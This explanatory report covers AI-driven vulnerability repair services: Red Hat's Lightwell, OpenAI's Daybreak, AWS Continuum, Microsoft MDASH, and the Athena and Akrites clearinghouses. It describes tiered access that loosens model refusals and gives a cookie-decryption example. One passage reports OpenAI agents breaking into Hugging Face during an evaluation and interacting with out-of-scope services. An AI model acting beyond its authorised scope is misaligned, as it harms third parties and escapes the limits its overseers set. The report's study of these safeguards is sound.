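*Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) lists the seven steps of a request to the Clearinghouse, the more expensive of the two subscriptions. A customer starts by reporting a flaw in a particular version of a package. Red Hat then triages the report, deciding how severe the flaw is, whether it applies to that version and how to fix it. Triage is easier if the package's developers have written down how people deploy the software, which inputs it trusts and what they count as a security bug. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that AI scanners also raise fewer false alarms when they can read such a document.

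In the third step, Red Hat writes a patch or backport for the exact version the customer runs. It coordinates with the upstream project to make sure the fix is technically acceptable to them. Next, Red Hat builds the corrected package on its own machines. This can be hard for old software, which may need a compiler and other tools from the same period. Matt Hicks, Red Hat's chief executive, told CRN that AI is probably better at finding flaws than at building old software. Red Hat then signs the package and attaches a record of how it was built. In the last step, the customer installs it.

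Customers don't have to wait for the maintainers to accept the patch. In Red Hat's *Patch delivery lifecycle*, which covers the cheaper Lightwell Network, subscribers receive the package before Red Hat submits the patch upstream, and public disclosure comes last. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell at Red Hat, similarly said that Clearinghouse members install a fix within hours and Red Hat contributes it upstream afterwards. It is unclear what the earlier coordination involves. If the maintainers haven't seen the patch before customers receive it, Red Hat can only guess whether they will accept it.

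A wrong guess would leave customers with a fork. In Duffy's example, a company gets a patch from a vendor, and the upstream project then fixes the same flaw differently. The company's copy no longer matches the public code, which makes later updates riskier. Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage* for the Network promises to maintain a fix until upstream accepts a suitable one. That protects subscribers but commits Red Hat to maintaining the kind of fork it said it wanted to avoid.

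Early delivery also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. Hicks said customers who see a patch appear during the embargo should probably apply it. Lightwell packages come with source code, so anyone with access can compare the repaired version with the old one and find the flaw, as attackers do with public patches. Having hundreds of subscribers makes a leak more likely. Red Hat could give an embargoed fix only to the members who asked for it, but everyone else would stay exposed longer.

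### What AI does and what engineers decide

IBM said in July that Lightwell combines frontier models and open models with human engineers. Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, wrote that AI handles the large volume of incoming threats while experts make "surgical fixes". Andrew Brown, Red Hat's chief revenue officer, similarly said that AI does the triage and experienced people work on the code.

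The Network's documentation describes a larger role for AI. Red Hat uses AI to help generate patches there, then runs automated tests and has a person validate every AI-generated patch before release. The two descriptions are compatible if engineers rewrite much of what the models produce, but engineers may instead mostly approve finished patches. Engineers have to understand a flaw to write a fix for it, but if they only approve the fix, they can more easily miss that it blocks only the reported attack, which was a common fault in the AI-written patches that PatchBench tested.

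Red Hat does try to catch this. Hicks said its first priority was quality, and that being confident in a fix requires "the uncomfortable work of building exploits" for the flaws. Engineers can then check that the exploit works on the old package and fails on the new one. As with CodeMender, this test rules out only that one exploit.

Red Hat also decides which flaws to fix for Network subscribers, based on how severe and exploitable they are and how widely they would affect other software. Clearinghouse members can request particular fixes, but only within a scope Red Hat has approved, according to IBM and Red Hat's current product page.

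### Backporting a fix to an old web server

IBM and Red Hat didn't name the Java libraries they repaired, so this backport is a hypothetical example based on a real flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2332* (2026) describes the flaw in Jetty, a Java library that applications use to receive web requests. The flaw affects five release lines, from 9.4 to 12.1. Suppose a bank's payment application uses Jetty 9.4.50, and the only public fix is in version 12.

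The flaw allows an attack called request smuggling. Banks often put a proxy in front of a server like Jetty to check each request before passing it on. An attacker writes a request so that Jetty treats it as ending earlier than the proxy does. The proxy passes it on as one harmless request, but Jetty processes it as two and answers the second, which the proxy never checked. The hidden request might ask for an administration page that the proxy normally blocks.

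Upgrading to Jetty 12 would remove the flaw, but Jetty 12 needs Java 17 or later, whereas 9.4 also runs on Java 8. If the payment application still uses Java 8, the bank has to move the whole application to a newer version and update or replace any other libraries that don't work with it. Jetty 12 also changed the interface for handlers, the code that processes each request. If the bank wrote its own handler to log payments, a programmer has to rewrite it. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed forced code changes like these as one reason companies struggle to install patches.

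The bank could write its own backport instead. But as Wright pointed out, a company that does this has to maintain its private version through every later flaw and update.

To make the backport, a Red Hat engineer would compare the last vulnerable release of Jetty 12 with the repaired one and pick out the lines that reject ambiguous requests. The engineer would then find the corresponding code in 9.4.50 and add an equivalent check. The handler interface and the required Java version wouldn't change, so the payment application should run as before.

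According to Red Hat's *Get started* (2026), each patch contains only the security fix, and Red Hat adds a suffix to the original version number. The repaired Jetty would be numbered 9.4.50.rhlw-00001. If Red Hat later fixed another flaw in the same release, it would publish 9.4.50.rhlw-00002 with both fixes.

The backport could still go wrong. If version 12 reads requests in one place but 9.4.50 reads them in two, an engineer who copied the check to only one of them would leave the other vulnerable. The check might rely on a function that behaves differently in the old release. It might also be too strict, and if another bank's old software has always sent slightly malformed requests, the repaired Jetty could start rejecting real payments.

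Red Hat tests packages to check that their original behavior hasn't changed, which should catch some of these mistakes. But Red Hat doesn't have the bank's application or the other bank's software, so the bank still has to run its own tests.

### Why a scanner may still flag the repaired package

After the bank installs the repaired Jetty, its vulnerability scanner may still report the flaw. Many scanners check only a component's version number against a public database. GCVE lists every 9.4 release up to 9.4.59 as affected, and 9.4.50 falls within that range even with Red Hat's fix. Red Hat has long warned customers that backporting causes such false alarms.

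The suffix helps only if the scanner can detect and interpret it. Red Hat has warned that JAR files (the usual packages for Java code) in its container products may lack its version label in both the file name and the description inside the file. Red Hat's *Middleware security scanning problem* says such errors affect the whole Java ecosystem, mainly because of how developers build Java software and share packages between products.

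Red Hat's own scanner, Clair, has had trouble with this too. In Red Hat's bug report *Non-RPM content "false positives"*, an engineer explained that Clair would keep flagging certain patched components unless Red Hat changed their versions to no longer match the database. That would stop the false alarms, but the scanner might then miss the next real flaw in the same component.

Besides the digital signature and the SBOM, each package comes with a signed provenance record of how Red Hat built the package. Red Hat says its builds meet Level 3 of SLSA, a public standard for protecting the build process from tampering. All of this could be correct for a package that still contained the flaw, so none of it is grounds for the scanner to drop the alarm.

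A VEX statement can do that by connecting a product and a CVE to a status such as "affected", "not affected" or "fixed". Here it would list CVE-2026-2332 as fixed in 9.4.50.rhlw-00001. The scanner must be able to read the statement and correctly identify both the product and the component, as Red Hat explains in its instructions for scanning companies.

HeroDevs, which sells a similar repair service, found that the scanner Trivy could still flag its repaired packages for Spring, a popular Java framework. Customers could stop this by loading HeroDevs' VEX statements into Trivy. Red Hat also publishes VEX data, but Hicks said most customers probably won't know how to read it and recommended IBM Concert, which can read it.

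A VEX statement is still only the vendor's claim. If the backport missed one of the places where Jetty reads requests, a statement marked "fixed" would make the scanner suppress a correct alert. A cautious bank would rerun the exploit on its own copy before accepting the statement.

If a flaw was previously unknown, no public database lists it yet, so the scanner raises no alarm about the old package. The bank has to notice the new Lightwell version without an alert from the scanner.

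### Getting the fix into production

Customers can connect their build tools to Lightwell with one configuration change, according to Red Hat's *Build tool integration benefits*. A team that has pinned Jetty to exactly 9.4.50 will probably still have to edit the version number, because Lightwell's 9.4.50.rhlw-00001 is a different version.

Hellekson wrote that a customer might receive a certified fix in 24 hours but need six to nine months to put it into production. He called Lightwell a "data firehose" and said companies that take more than a couple of weeks to install a patch should fix their own processes first. Network subscribers have to do most of the installation work themselves, since Red Hat's support excludes technical help with applying patches. The Clearinghouse includes a security account manager.

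Red Hat illustrates its plan with a demonstration set at a fictional company, Acme Corp. Overnight, an AI agent works through 298 patches for 29 applications. It merges 286 into the company's code automatically and leaves 12 for a person to review. Changes to a wire-transfer service need human approval, while those to an internal benefits application go through once they pass the tests. This is a sensible way to divide the work if the tests are good. Red Hat says it cuts the time from 90 days to nine minutes, but that figure comes from the demonstration and was not measured at a customer.

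### What the catalog contains

IBM and Red Hat have described the size of the catalog in different ways:

| Date | Total | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | More than 6,500 | "Remediated" dependencies |
| July 22 | More than 7,500 | Patches |
| August 4 | More than 8,000 | "Validated and remediated package versions" |

The July 22 number comes from CRN's report on IBM's earnings call. In August, IBM (2026) said the catalog had grown from 6,500 package versions, so the original total probably counted versions too. If so, ten repaired versions of one library count as ten, and the catalog covers far fewer than 6,500 separate libraries.

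The August wording also doesn't make clear how many of these packages contain a fix. Lightwell's "Remediated" repositories hold packages with backported fixes, while its "Validated" repositories hold upstream code that Red Hat has rebuilt and signed but not patched. If IBM counted both kinds together, fewer than 6,500 packages in the July catalog had fixes. IBM may instead have meant that it validated every fixed package, which would fit its July announcement, where it called all 6,500 "remediated".

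The same distinction may explain the confusion over Python. IBM said in July that the catalog included Python, and Red Hat's instructions from later that month listed addresses for both kinds of Python repositories. Red Hat's *Lightwell Network Demo* (2026), published on July 30, used the Python library `cryptography` as an example. Red Hat advertised the demo as showing backported fixes for "thousands of Java and Python packages".

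Yet in October, *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) reported that Python was still on the roadmap, along with JavaScript and .NET. IBM's product page also described the expansion to Python as planned.

The most likely explanation is that subscribers could get some Python packages in July, but Red Hat had not yet started repairing Python libraries on the same scale as Java ones. Many of the early Python packages may have been signed rebuilds without a fix. Red Hat's *Get help with the Lightwell Network* supports this, because it shows customers where to find SBOMs and provenance records for both languages but offers downloadable vulnerability data only for repaired Java packages. However, Red Hat might have repaired Python packages without publishing the data.

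### More than 400 flaws without names

On August 4, IBM reported fixes for 64 previously undisclosed flaws. By October 6, IBM and Red Hat had found and fixed more than 400 in "widely used Java libraries" and backported the fixes. If both totals count the same kind of flaw, they fixed at least 336 more in nine weeks, or about 37 a week. This is fast for backporting, although a team can find and fix several related flaws in one library more quickly than the same number in unrelated libraries.

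The October announcement named no libraries and gave no CVE numbers or severity ratings. It called the 400 "vulnerabilities" in one place and "bugs" in another, but many real bugs are not vulnerabilities, as curl's maintainers found when they checked reports from Anthropic's model.

IBM justified the work by saying that AI agents can combine several "lower-risk" weaknesses into a serious attack, which suggests that many of the 400 flaws were not dangerous alone. IBM's argument is reasonable, since one small flaw might reveal an internal address and another might let an attacker send a request to it. But IBM didn't say that any of the 400 could be combined like this, or that attackers had used any of them.

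There is also no figure for how many fixes upstream maintainers have accepted, and a project can reject a contribution or leave it unreviewed for months. Lightwell's 400 counts the fixes that IBM and Red Hat made themselves, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's total of 629 flaws patched upstream by November.

Embargoes are a good reason to keep some details private, because naming a library would tell attackers where to look. They probably also explain why Red Hat's *Lightwell Network* page still listed "No current advisories" in late August, weeks after IBM reported the first 64 fixes. But IBM could give the number of flaws at each severity level, and the number of fixes accepted upstream, without identifying any library. It could also publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does, so that outsiders could check the total once the embargoes end.

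### From thousands of packages to millions

In July, IBM and Red Hat said they expected the catalog to grow "rapidly from thousands to millions" of repaired packages. Between July 8 and August 4 it grew by about 1,500 packages, or roughly 390 a week. At that pace, the catalog would take almost 50 years to reach one million. IBM gave no new catalog total in its announcements of October 6 and December 1.

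The early pace is probably a poor guide to later output, because Red Hat was still setting up the service and said it had put quality before volume. Hicks gave CRN a hypothetical rate of 10,000 new packages a week, which would take the catalog from 8,000 to one million in just under two years. If validating each package took an engineer two hours (an invented figure), IBM would need 500 people working full time to keep up that rate. It could manage this if even a small part of its 20,000 engineers actually work on Lightwell.

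Counting each repaired version as a package also makes a million packages easier to reach. The affected ranges for the Jetty flaw include as many as 156 version numbers across the five release lines. If Red Hat repaired them all, that one flaw could add 156 packages to the catalog. At that rate, fixing about 6,400 flaws would produce a million packages, and most customers would never use most of them.

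Hicks expected customers to struggle with the volume, because Red Hat would keep changing packages already in the catalog while adding new ones. For a bank, the total matters less than how many of its own pinned versions Lightwell covers and how quickly the bank can install the fixes.

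## OpenAI's Daybreak, Amazon's Continuum and similar company tools

Lightwell's subscribers receive finished packages, while OpenAI and Amazon sell tools that write a patch for the customer's own code and leave the customer to approve it. Microsoft announced a related system, MDASH, whose best-known results are flaws it helped find in Windows. OpenAI has published the most results of the three, but they mostly concern finding and exploiting flaws and provide little evidence about whether the patches are correct.

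### Who gets OpenAI's less restricted models

A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a developer or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity, but these safeguards also obstruct honest security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on February 5, announced a trial scheme in which its models refuse fewer requests from users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

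Trusted Access supplies a model, so whether it only finds flaws or also fixes them depends on what the user asks it to do. OpenAI added scanning and patching tools with Daybreak, which it launched on May 11, as reported by Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. The main model at first was GPT-5.5. In August OpenAI split the access scheme into two tiers, Blue and Red. At the end of November, OpenAI listed these terms:

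| Access | Who can get it | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, not individuals | All of the above, the newer general models and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with separate approval | Selected Red members | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

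Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse Blue members' requests as often as anyone else's, so an independent researcher has to choose between the newest model and a less restricted one.

The difference between the tiers is large for the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described a test built from requests that the company's general models usually refuse, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red members, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about the refusals. Despite its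 low score on this test, Blue is still useful for reviewing code or checking a patch.

One of the published examples is a request for a program that gets around the Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester might need such a program, but a thief could also use it, because stolen cookies can let someone into accounts without a password. The safety of the Red tier therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's vetting and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the extra identification won't prevent all misuse.

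GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on two tests. When OpenAI asked models to search a program for flaws and write a report, Cyber scored below Sol, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better at attacking V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, under the test's usual limit on the number of steps.

### How Daybreak repairs code

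Daybreak's repair tool, Codex Security, works inside OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. It starts from a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want from a program and how they could get it. If the customer doesn't have one, the tool writes it. It then looks for plausible flaws, checks whether an attacker can reach them, gathers evidence, and writes and tests a patch. Developers decide which findings to pursue and which changes to apply. They can also import findings from other scanners or a bug bounty and have Codex work through the backlog.

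OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported on June 22 that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The second figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't explain how the software decides, and a finding might disappear because a developer deleted the code for some other reason. OpenAI also didn't break down the findings by severity. The total isn't comparable to Anthropic's 629 upstream patches, since Codex customers mostly own the code they scan.

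More than 250 OpenAI employees took part in an emergency security sprint across over 100 of the company's own service areas, with Codex writing all the patches. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, employees closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI has since turned the process into what it calls a Defense Factory, in which agents scan continuously and prepare tested fixes, and people review consequential changes.

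Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% by attacking a running copy of the software. The rest were not all false alarms, because some tests failed due to a missing component or incorrect settings. Among findings that went through this testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings.

OpenAI reversed only 0.53% of the fixes. This suggests that few of them caused obvious trouble, but the low rate wouldn't reveal incomplete patches like those in PatchBench. OpenAI also found that some patches had entered its shared code without reaching all the machines that needed them, so it expanded its checks of live systems. Other companies would benefit from similar checks, since counting only merged patches can make a company look safer than it is.

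### Flaws found in other people's software

OpenAI also uses its models to find flaws in software it doesn't own. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protective barriers. In one, the compiler skipped a check when converting values to integers, so a missing value could become a huge number. A program that used this number as a position in a list could then read or overwrite memory outside the list. Google has fixed this flaw. In August OpenAI was still disclosing other findings, including more than 400 in an unnamed operating system kernel.

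GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and 948 working exploits for Linux that let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it.

The Linux number counts exploits, not new discoveries. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and exploited 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same tools. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings with suggested fixes to Linux developers, and sent tests and suggested fixes for the Firefox flaws to Mozilla.

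More capable agents also need to stay within the limits their users set. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber interacted with out-of-scope services in 0.07% of cases, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI recorded no failures. However, the tests can't include every situation an agent will meet on a customer's network.

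OpenAI has a separate program, Patch the Planet, for open source maintainers who can't cope with more reports. It pays researchers, led by the security firm Trail of Bits, to agree on priorities with each project's maintainers, remove duplicates, and submit patches. OpenAI says Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before submitting it, whereas Anthropic had sent well over half of its reports without outside review.

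More than 30 projects had signed up by June 22, including curl, Go and Python. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, fixed their issues almost immediately. The team also improved python.org's process for publishing releases, which can prevent future mistakes. The main drawback is that expert reviewers are scarce, so this kind of help will be hard to extend to thousands of projects.

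On September 3 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and other support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open source maintainers get priority, starting in the United States. By that date about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak.

The promise is more specific than IBM's $5 billion, because OpenAI aims for recipients to use the access within six months. But OpenAI didn't say whether it values that access at list prices, which could be higher than what it costs OpenAI to provide. A small water company may also have nobody who can judge a patch. OpenAI is trying to address this with a training pilot with MS-ISAC, an organization that helps state and local bodies defend their networks.

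### AWS Continuum

Amazon's cloud division handles more of the work from scanning to repair in one product. AWS (2026) announced Continuum on June 17 as a service that finds, ranks, proves and repairs security flaws. Its first part, for flaws in code, opened as a gated preview, so customers needed AWS's permission to join.

Continuum scans code and takes in findings from the customer's existing tools. It can rank the findings using data the customer already keeps in AWS, as well as documents, messages and business priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Unveils 'Continuum,' an AI-Powered Vulnerability Management Platform*. If the documents are accurate and up to date, they could give Continuum information that a map of network connections lacks, such as the fact that an unremarkable server runs the payroll.

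Continuum next builds a working attack in a sandbox. If the flaw proves real, it can apply a quick, reversible measure within limits the customer has set, then send a lasting fix through the customer's usual review. The AWS Weekly Brief (2026), an unofficial newsletter, describes this sequence. The order makes sense if the quick measure resembles a virtual patch, because a company can undo a bad firewall rule much more easily than a bad code change.

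Continuum starts in a learning mode in which people review its work. Customers can later let it do more automatically for particular categories of flaw and levels of risk. For instance, a bank could let Continuum handle an internal test site by itself but require approval for any change to its payment system.

AWS also moved Security Agent, its existing tool for testing web applications, into Continuum. In June AWS added a feature that checks the code scanner's findings by simulating exploits. According to AWS, customers have been able since August to limit how many hours a test runs and to recheck a repaired flaw. A limit keeps the bill down, but a test that stops early may miss flaws.

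Amazon's product range has confused some customers. In a post quoted by InfoQ (2026), AWS specialist Yan Cui complained that Continuum overlapped with services AWS still offered separately. Security Agent had become part of Continuum only six months after its release but still had its own product page.

AWS has kept adding to Continuum. In August it connected the service to three programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and its own Kiro (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ OpenAI And Anthropic Coding Integrations To Drive AI Wins Via Security*). On December 1 it announced modules for malicious open source packages, attacks in progress and AI agents that employees run without the company's knowledge. Boero (2026), in *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes*, reported that Continuum now uses both Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber. Google also promised to combine different companies'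 models in CodeMender.

Results from Continuum customers are hard to find. More results are available from AWS's Project C2, which Brooker (2026) introduced on the same day in *Project C2*. C2 finds and fixes rare bugs in open source software by combining AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what a program can do. iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*, which probably describes the same project, reported 800 bugs in 22 projects. Many of these may be ordinary errors that an attacker couldn't use.

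### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft (2026) announced MDASH on May 12, one day after Daybreak, and invited customers to apply for a private preview. Several of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. More than 100 specialized agents scan code, check and debate one another's findings, and try to prove that a flaw is real. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New Agentic AI Security Multi-Model Defense System* (2026) reports that the system had helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical flaws that let an attacker run code remotely.

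Microsoft tested MDASH on CyberGym, which measures whether an AI system can reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities, but not whether it can patch them. Thurrott's *Now Microsoft Has an Agentic AI System for Finding Security Vulnerabilities Too* quoted Microsoft as saying that it led the next entry by roughly five points. The summary site daily.dev gave the score as 88.45%, or about 1,333 of the vulnerabilities. In June GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% without help from other models, and Wiz's research system has reached 90.9%.

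The same site reported that MDASH found between 96% and 100% of the known flaws in sets of past flaws from Microsoft's code. Outside models had not trained on this private code, so memorization probably explains less of the result than it would for open source software. But the percentages don't account for false alarms. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) says MDASH also helps repair flaws, though the public results cover finding them.

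### Overlap with Google, and repairs left to others

Continuum is the closest match for Google's platform. Both can rank a flaw using information about the customer's systems, confirm it with an attack, and prepare a fix for approval. A company that uses both clouds could get two lists that rank the same flaws differently, and would have to decide which to follow.

Codex Security competes more directly with CodeMender than with Wiz. During OpenAI's sprint, employees and agents had to list the company's systems and find out who owned each one, work that Wiz already does for its customers. The products can also work together. Wiz and IBM were both among OpenAI's partners in June, and partners may use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell.

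MDASH mainly overlaps with the scanning part of Google's platform. Microsoft's own engineers can make the repairs when the company uses it on Windows, but OpenAI's work on Linux and Firefox and AWS's work on open source projects depend on other people to accept the fixes. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have all joined Akrites, which tries to coordinate vulnerability reports.

A company could also ask Codex to patch its old copy of an open source library, but it would then have to maintain the patched copy itself. Lightwell's customers pay Red Hat to do that work.

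## Athena, Akrites and the other shared clearinghouses

Red Hat can spread the cost of a fix over many subscribers, but other companies may be repairing the same flaw at the same time. In June 2026, two groups set up clearinghouses to share this work. Athena, led by the software company Chainguard, gives its members repaired packages before a flaw becomes public. Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, tries to combine everyone's findings into one report, with a patch, for the original maintainers. Several banks and the US government started related schemes. By August, before its planned opening, Akrites had received thousands of reports, but that count doesn't show how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

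### Fifty finders and one maintainer

Brian Fox is a co-founder of Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central, the main public source of Java packages. He pointed out that open source software doesn't become 50 times safer when 50 organizations find the same vulnerability. One maintainer probably still has to understand the flaw and write the fix, and now has 49 duplicate reports to read.

The share of duplicate reports grows quickly as more companies scan the same code. Suppose a library has 100 flaws and two companies each find 60 of them at random. About 36 flaws will appear in both sets, so 36 of the 120 reports (30%) will be duplicates. With five such companies, about 201 of the 300 reports (67%) will be duplicates. Companies that use the same model will probably overlap even more, because it tends to find the same mistakes each time.

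Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, who became Akrites' chief technology officer in June, estimated that 30% of its early reports were duplicates (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Some of these may come from one finder reporting the same flaw more than once. Anthropic, a founding member of Akrites, has found many duplicates among its own reports.

Removing duplicates isn't enough. If Akrites had 3,000 reports, a 30% cut would still leave 2,100 to check and repair. Spotting duplicates also takes judgment, since one finder may describe a crash while another describes the mistake that caused it. Akrites uses language models to compare reports. Missing a duplicate wastes some of a maintainer's time, but treating two separate flaws as one is worse because the second may never get fixed.

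### Athena's private repairs

Athena began when BNY and JPMorganChase told Chainguard, which sells secured builds of open source software, that frontier models were finding flaws in their open source packages that the banks weren't equipped to fix, Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Infosecurity Magazine. IBM had named both banks as early adopters of Lightwell less than three weeks before Chainguard announced Athena on June 16. Athena's other members include Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and PwC.

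Members submit flaws they found with the models available to them, including those from Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and rebuilds the affected packages on an automated system it already used to build and test thousands of open source projects. Members can install the repaired versions before anyone discloses the flaws.

Other members work on protection that doesn't require a new package. Network and cloud companies can block an attack before it reaches the flawed program, and security companies add virtual patches and rules that detect attempted attacks. With a flaw like the one in Jetty, a network company could reject the ambiguous requests before they reach the bank's server. This is useful when a bank needs months to install a patch, or when there is no patch yet. It carries some risk, because anyone who can read a blocking rule learns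 what kind of request is dangerous.

Athena then coordinates disclosure to the upstream projects. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), it removes duplicates and sends reports in batches so that maintainers don't have to answer each member separately.

Chainguard said that by late June Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. In early July its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, put the total at more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them high or critical in severity. The total doubled within about two weeks, probably because members handed over findings they already had.

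Lorenc called Athena's 40,000 findings vulnerabilities, but many are probably unconfirmed or duplicated. In Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, Ulises Gascon cited a count of 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 through October 29. If Athena's findings were all separate, confirmed flaws, they would equal 45% of that total. Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, counted before triage, are a better comparison.

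Like IBM, Lorenc argued that minor bugs can be combined into a serious attack, so the number of serious flaws understates the danger. But false alarms and duplicates inflate that number.

The patch count is a better measure of Athena's work, but it is also hard to interpret. One patch for every ten findings could mean that Chainguard had a long queue, or that most of the findings didn't need a patch of their own. Neither set of numbers includes how many patches upstream maintainers accepted. Acceptance matters because a maintainer who fixes the flaw differently leaves Athena's members with a fork. When Chainguard joined Akrites, Lorenc warned that without coordination, fixes would "fragment across different patches and forks".

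### What Akrites asks of its members

The Linux Foundation announced Akrites on June 25, nine days after Athena. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted how similar the two sounded. They differ mainly in who benefits first. Athena repairs packages for its members and then goes to the maintainers, while Akrites aims to get fixes into the upstream projects, where everyone can use them.

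Akrites' founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat and Chainguard, so most of the companies whose products are described above have also promised to cooperate on the code they all depend on. Each member must lend it one to ten engineers and pay a fee based on its membership tier. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

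The founding announcement listed 19 members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. Under the membership rules, they would together supply between 19 and 190 engineers. That is a small team for all of open source, but their job is narrower than that of Red Hat's engineers because they mainly fix the latest version of a project and don't maintain backports for each customer.

The engineers form a shared security incident response team, which handles reports for many projects. Its most delicate task is acting as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages. The Linux Foundation limited the job to packages with no active maintainer, so Akrites can't use it to take over a project whose volunteers are slow. This role could help with the abandoned projects that Robinson worries about, though someone would have to keep maintaining each one after the first repair.

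### From a report to an upstream patch

A report to Akrites has to come with a patch. "Just finding the problem is not useful," Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine. This rule should discourage people from sending in raw scanner output, and it moves work from unpaid maintainers to companies that can afford AI models. But a model can write a patch almost as easily as a report. As the PatchBench results showed, such a patch can stop the original exploit and still be wrong, so Akrites has to check the patch as carefully as the report.

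The Akrites team first ranks the reports, using lists of issues that matter to its members. Reports from Lightwell or Athena take priority. For each report, the team checks the exploit, the tests and the suggested fix, then merges reports of the same flaw. It sets an embargo that follows the upstream project's policy and submits the patch to the maintainers for review. Akrites publishes the details after the embargo ends and the maintainers accept the patch.

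Serving members' priorities first is a reasonable way to reward companies that lend engineers, but a flaw in a library used mostly by schools or small hospitals could go unfixed for longer, much as it could under Lightwell.

Some open source developers wondered whether Akrites would duplicate the private mailing list that Linux distributions use for flaws under embargo. Akrites takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates, arranges repairs, and coordinates disclosure. In the public thread *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, explained that the list covers only the last of these stages. Distributions, which package Linux with other software, receive a fix through the list once the project has finished it, so they can prepare their packages. Coopersmith hoped Akrites would use the list instead of creating a rival.

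Perron (2026), who directs Akrites' response team, replied that the team was already looking into this and promised not to pass "generic findings" straight to maintainers. By default, Akrites will first prepare a validated report and a patch, though it will try to involve maintainers while developing the fix. If it does this consistently, what maintainers receive will be much closer to what OpenAI's Patch the Planet provides than to Anthropic's unreviewed reports.

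It is still unclear what happens if an active maintainer never reviews the patch. Akrites can't publish under its normal process, and it can't step in as maintainer of last resort either. Anthropic handles such cases with disclosure deadlines, which will be shorter from January. If Anthropic sends a flaw through Akrites, the two organizations will have to agree on which disclosure period applies.

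### Whether secrecy still helps

Akrites keeps flaws confidential until a fix is ready. Its founding letter called an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package "in effect, a weapon". Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, doubted that secrecy would work. He argued that a flaw AI models can find isn't really secret, and that treating it as secret may only delay the fix.

Open source projects often leave public clues about a flaw while fixing it, because their developers work in the open and a small change to the code can reveal what was wrong. Computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into a working exploit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He proposes writing and releasing patches faster.

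Akrites' duplicates partly support Corbet's argument, since they suggest that several people find the same flaws. But if 30 of every 100 reports are duplicates, the other 70 describe different flaws, and at most 30 of those can have a second report. So at least 40 of the 70, or 57%, were reported to Akrites only once. Attackers don't send their findings to Akrites, so they may also have found some of these flaws. Even so, publishing all of them immediately would give attackers many flaws they probably didn't know about.

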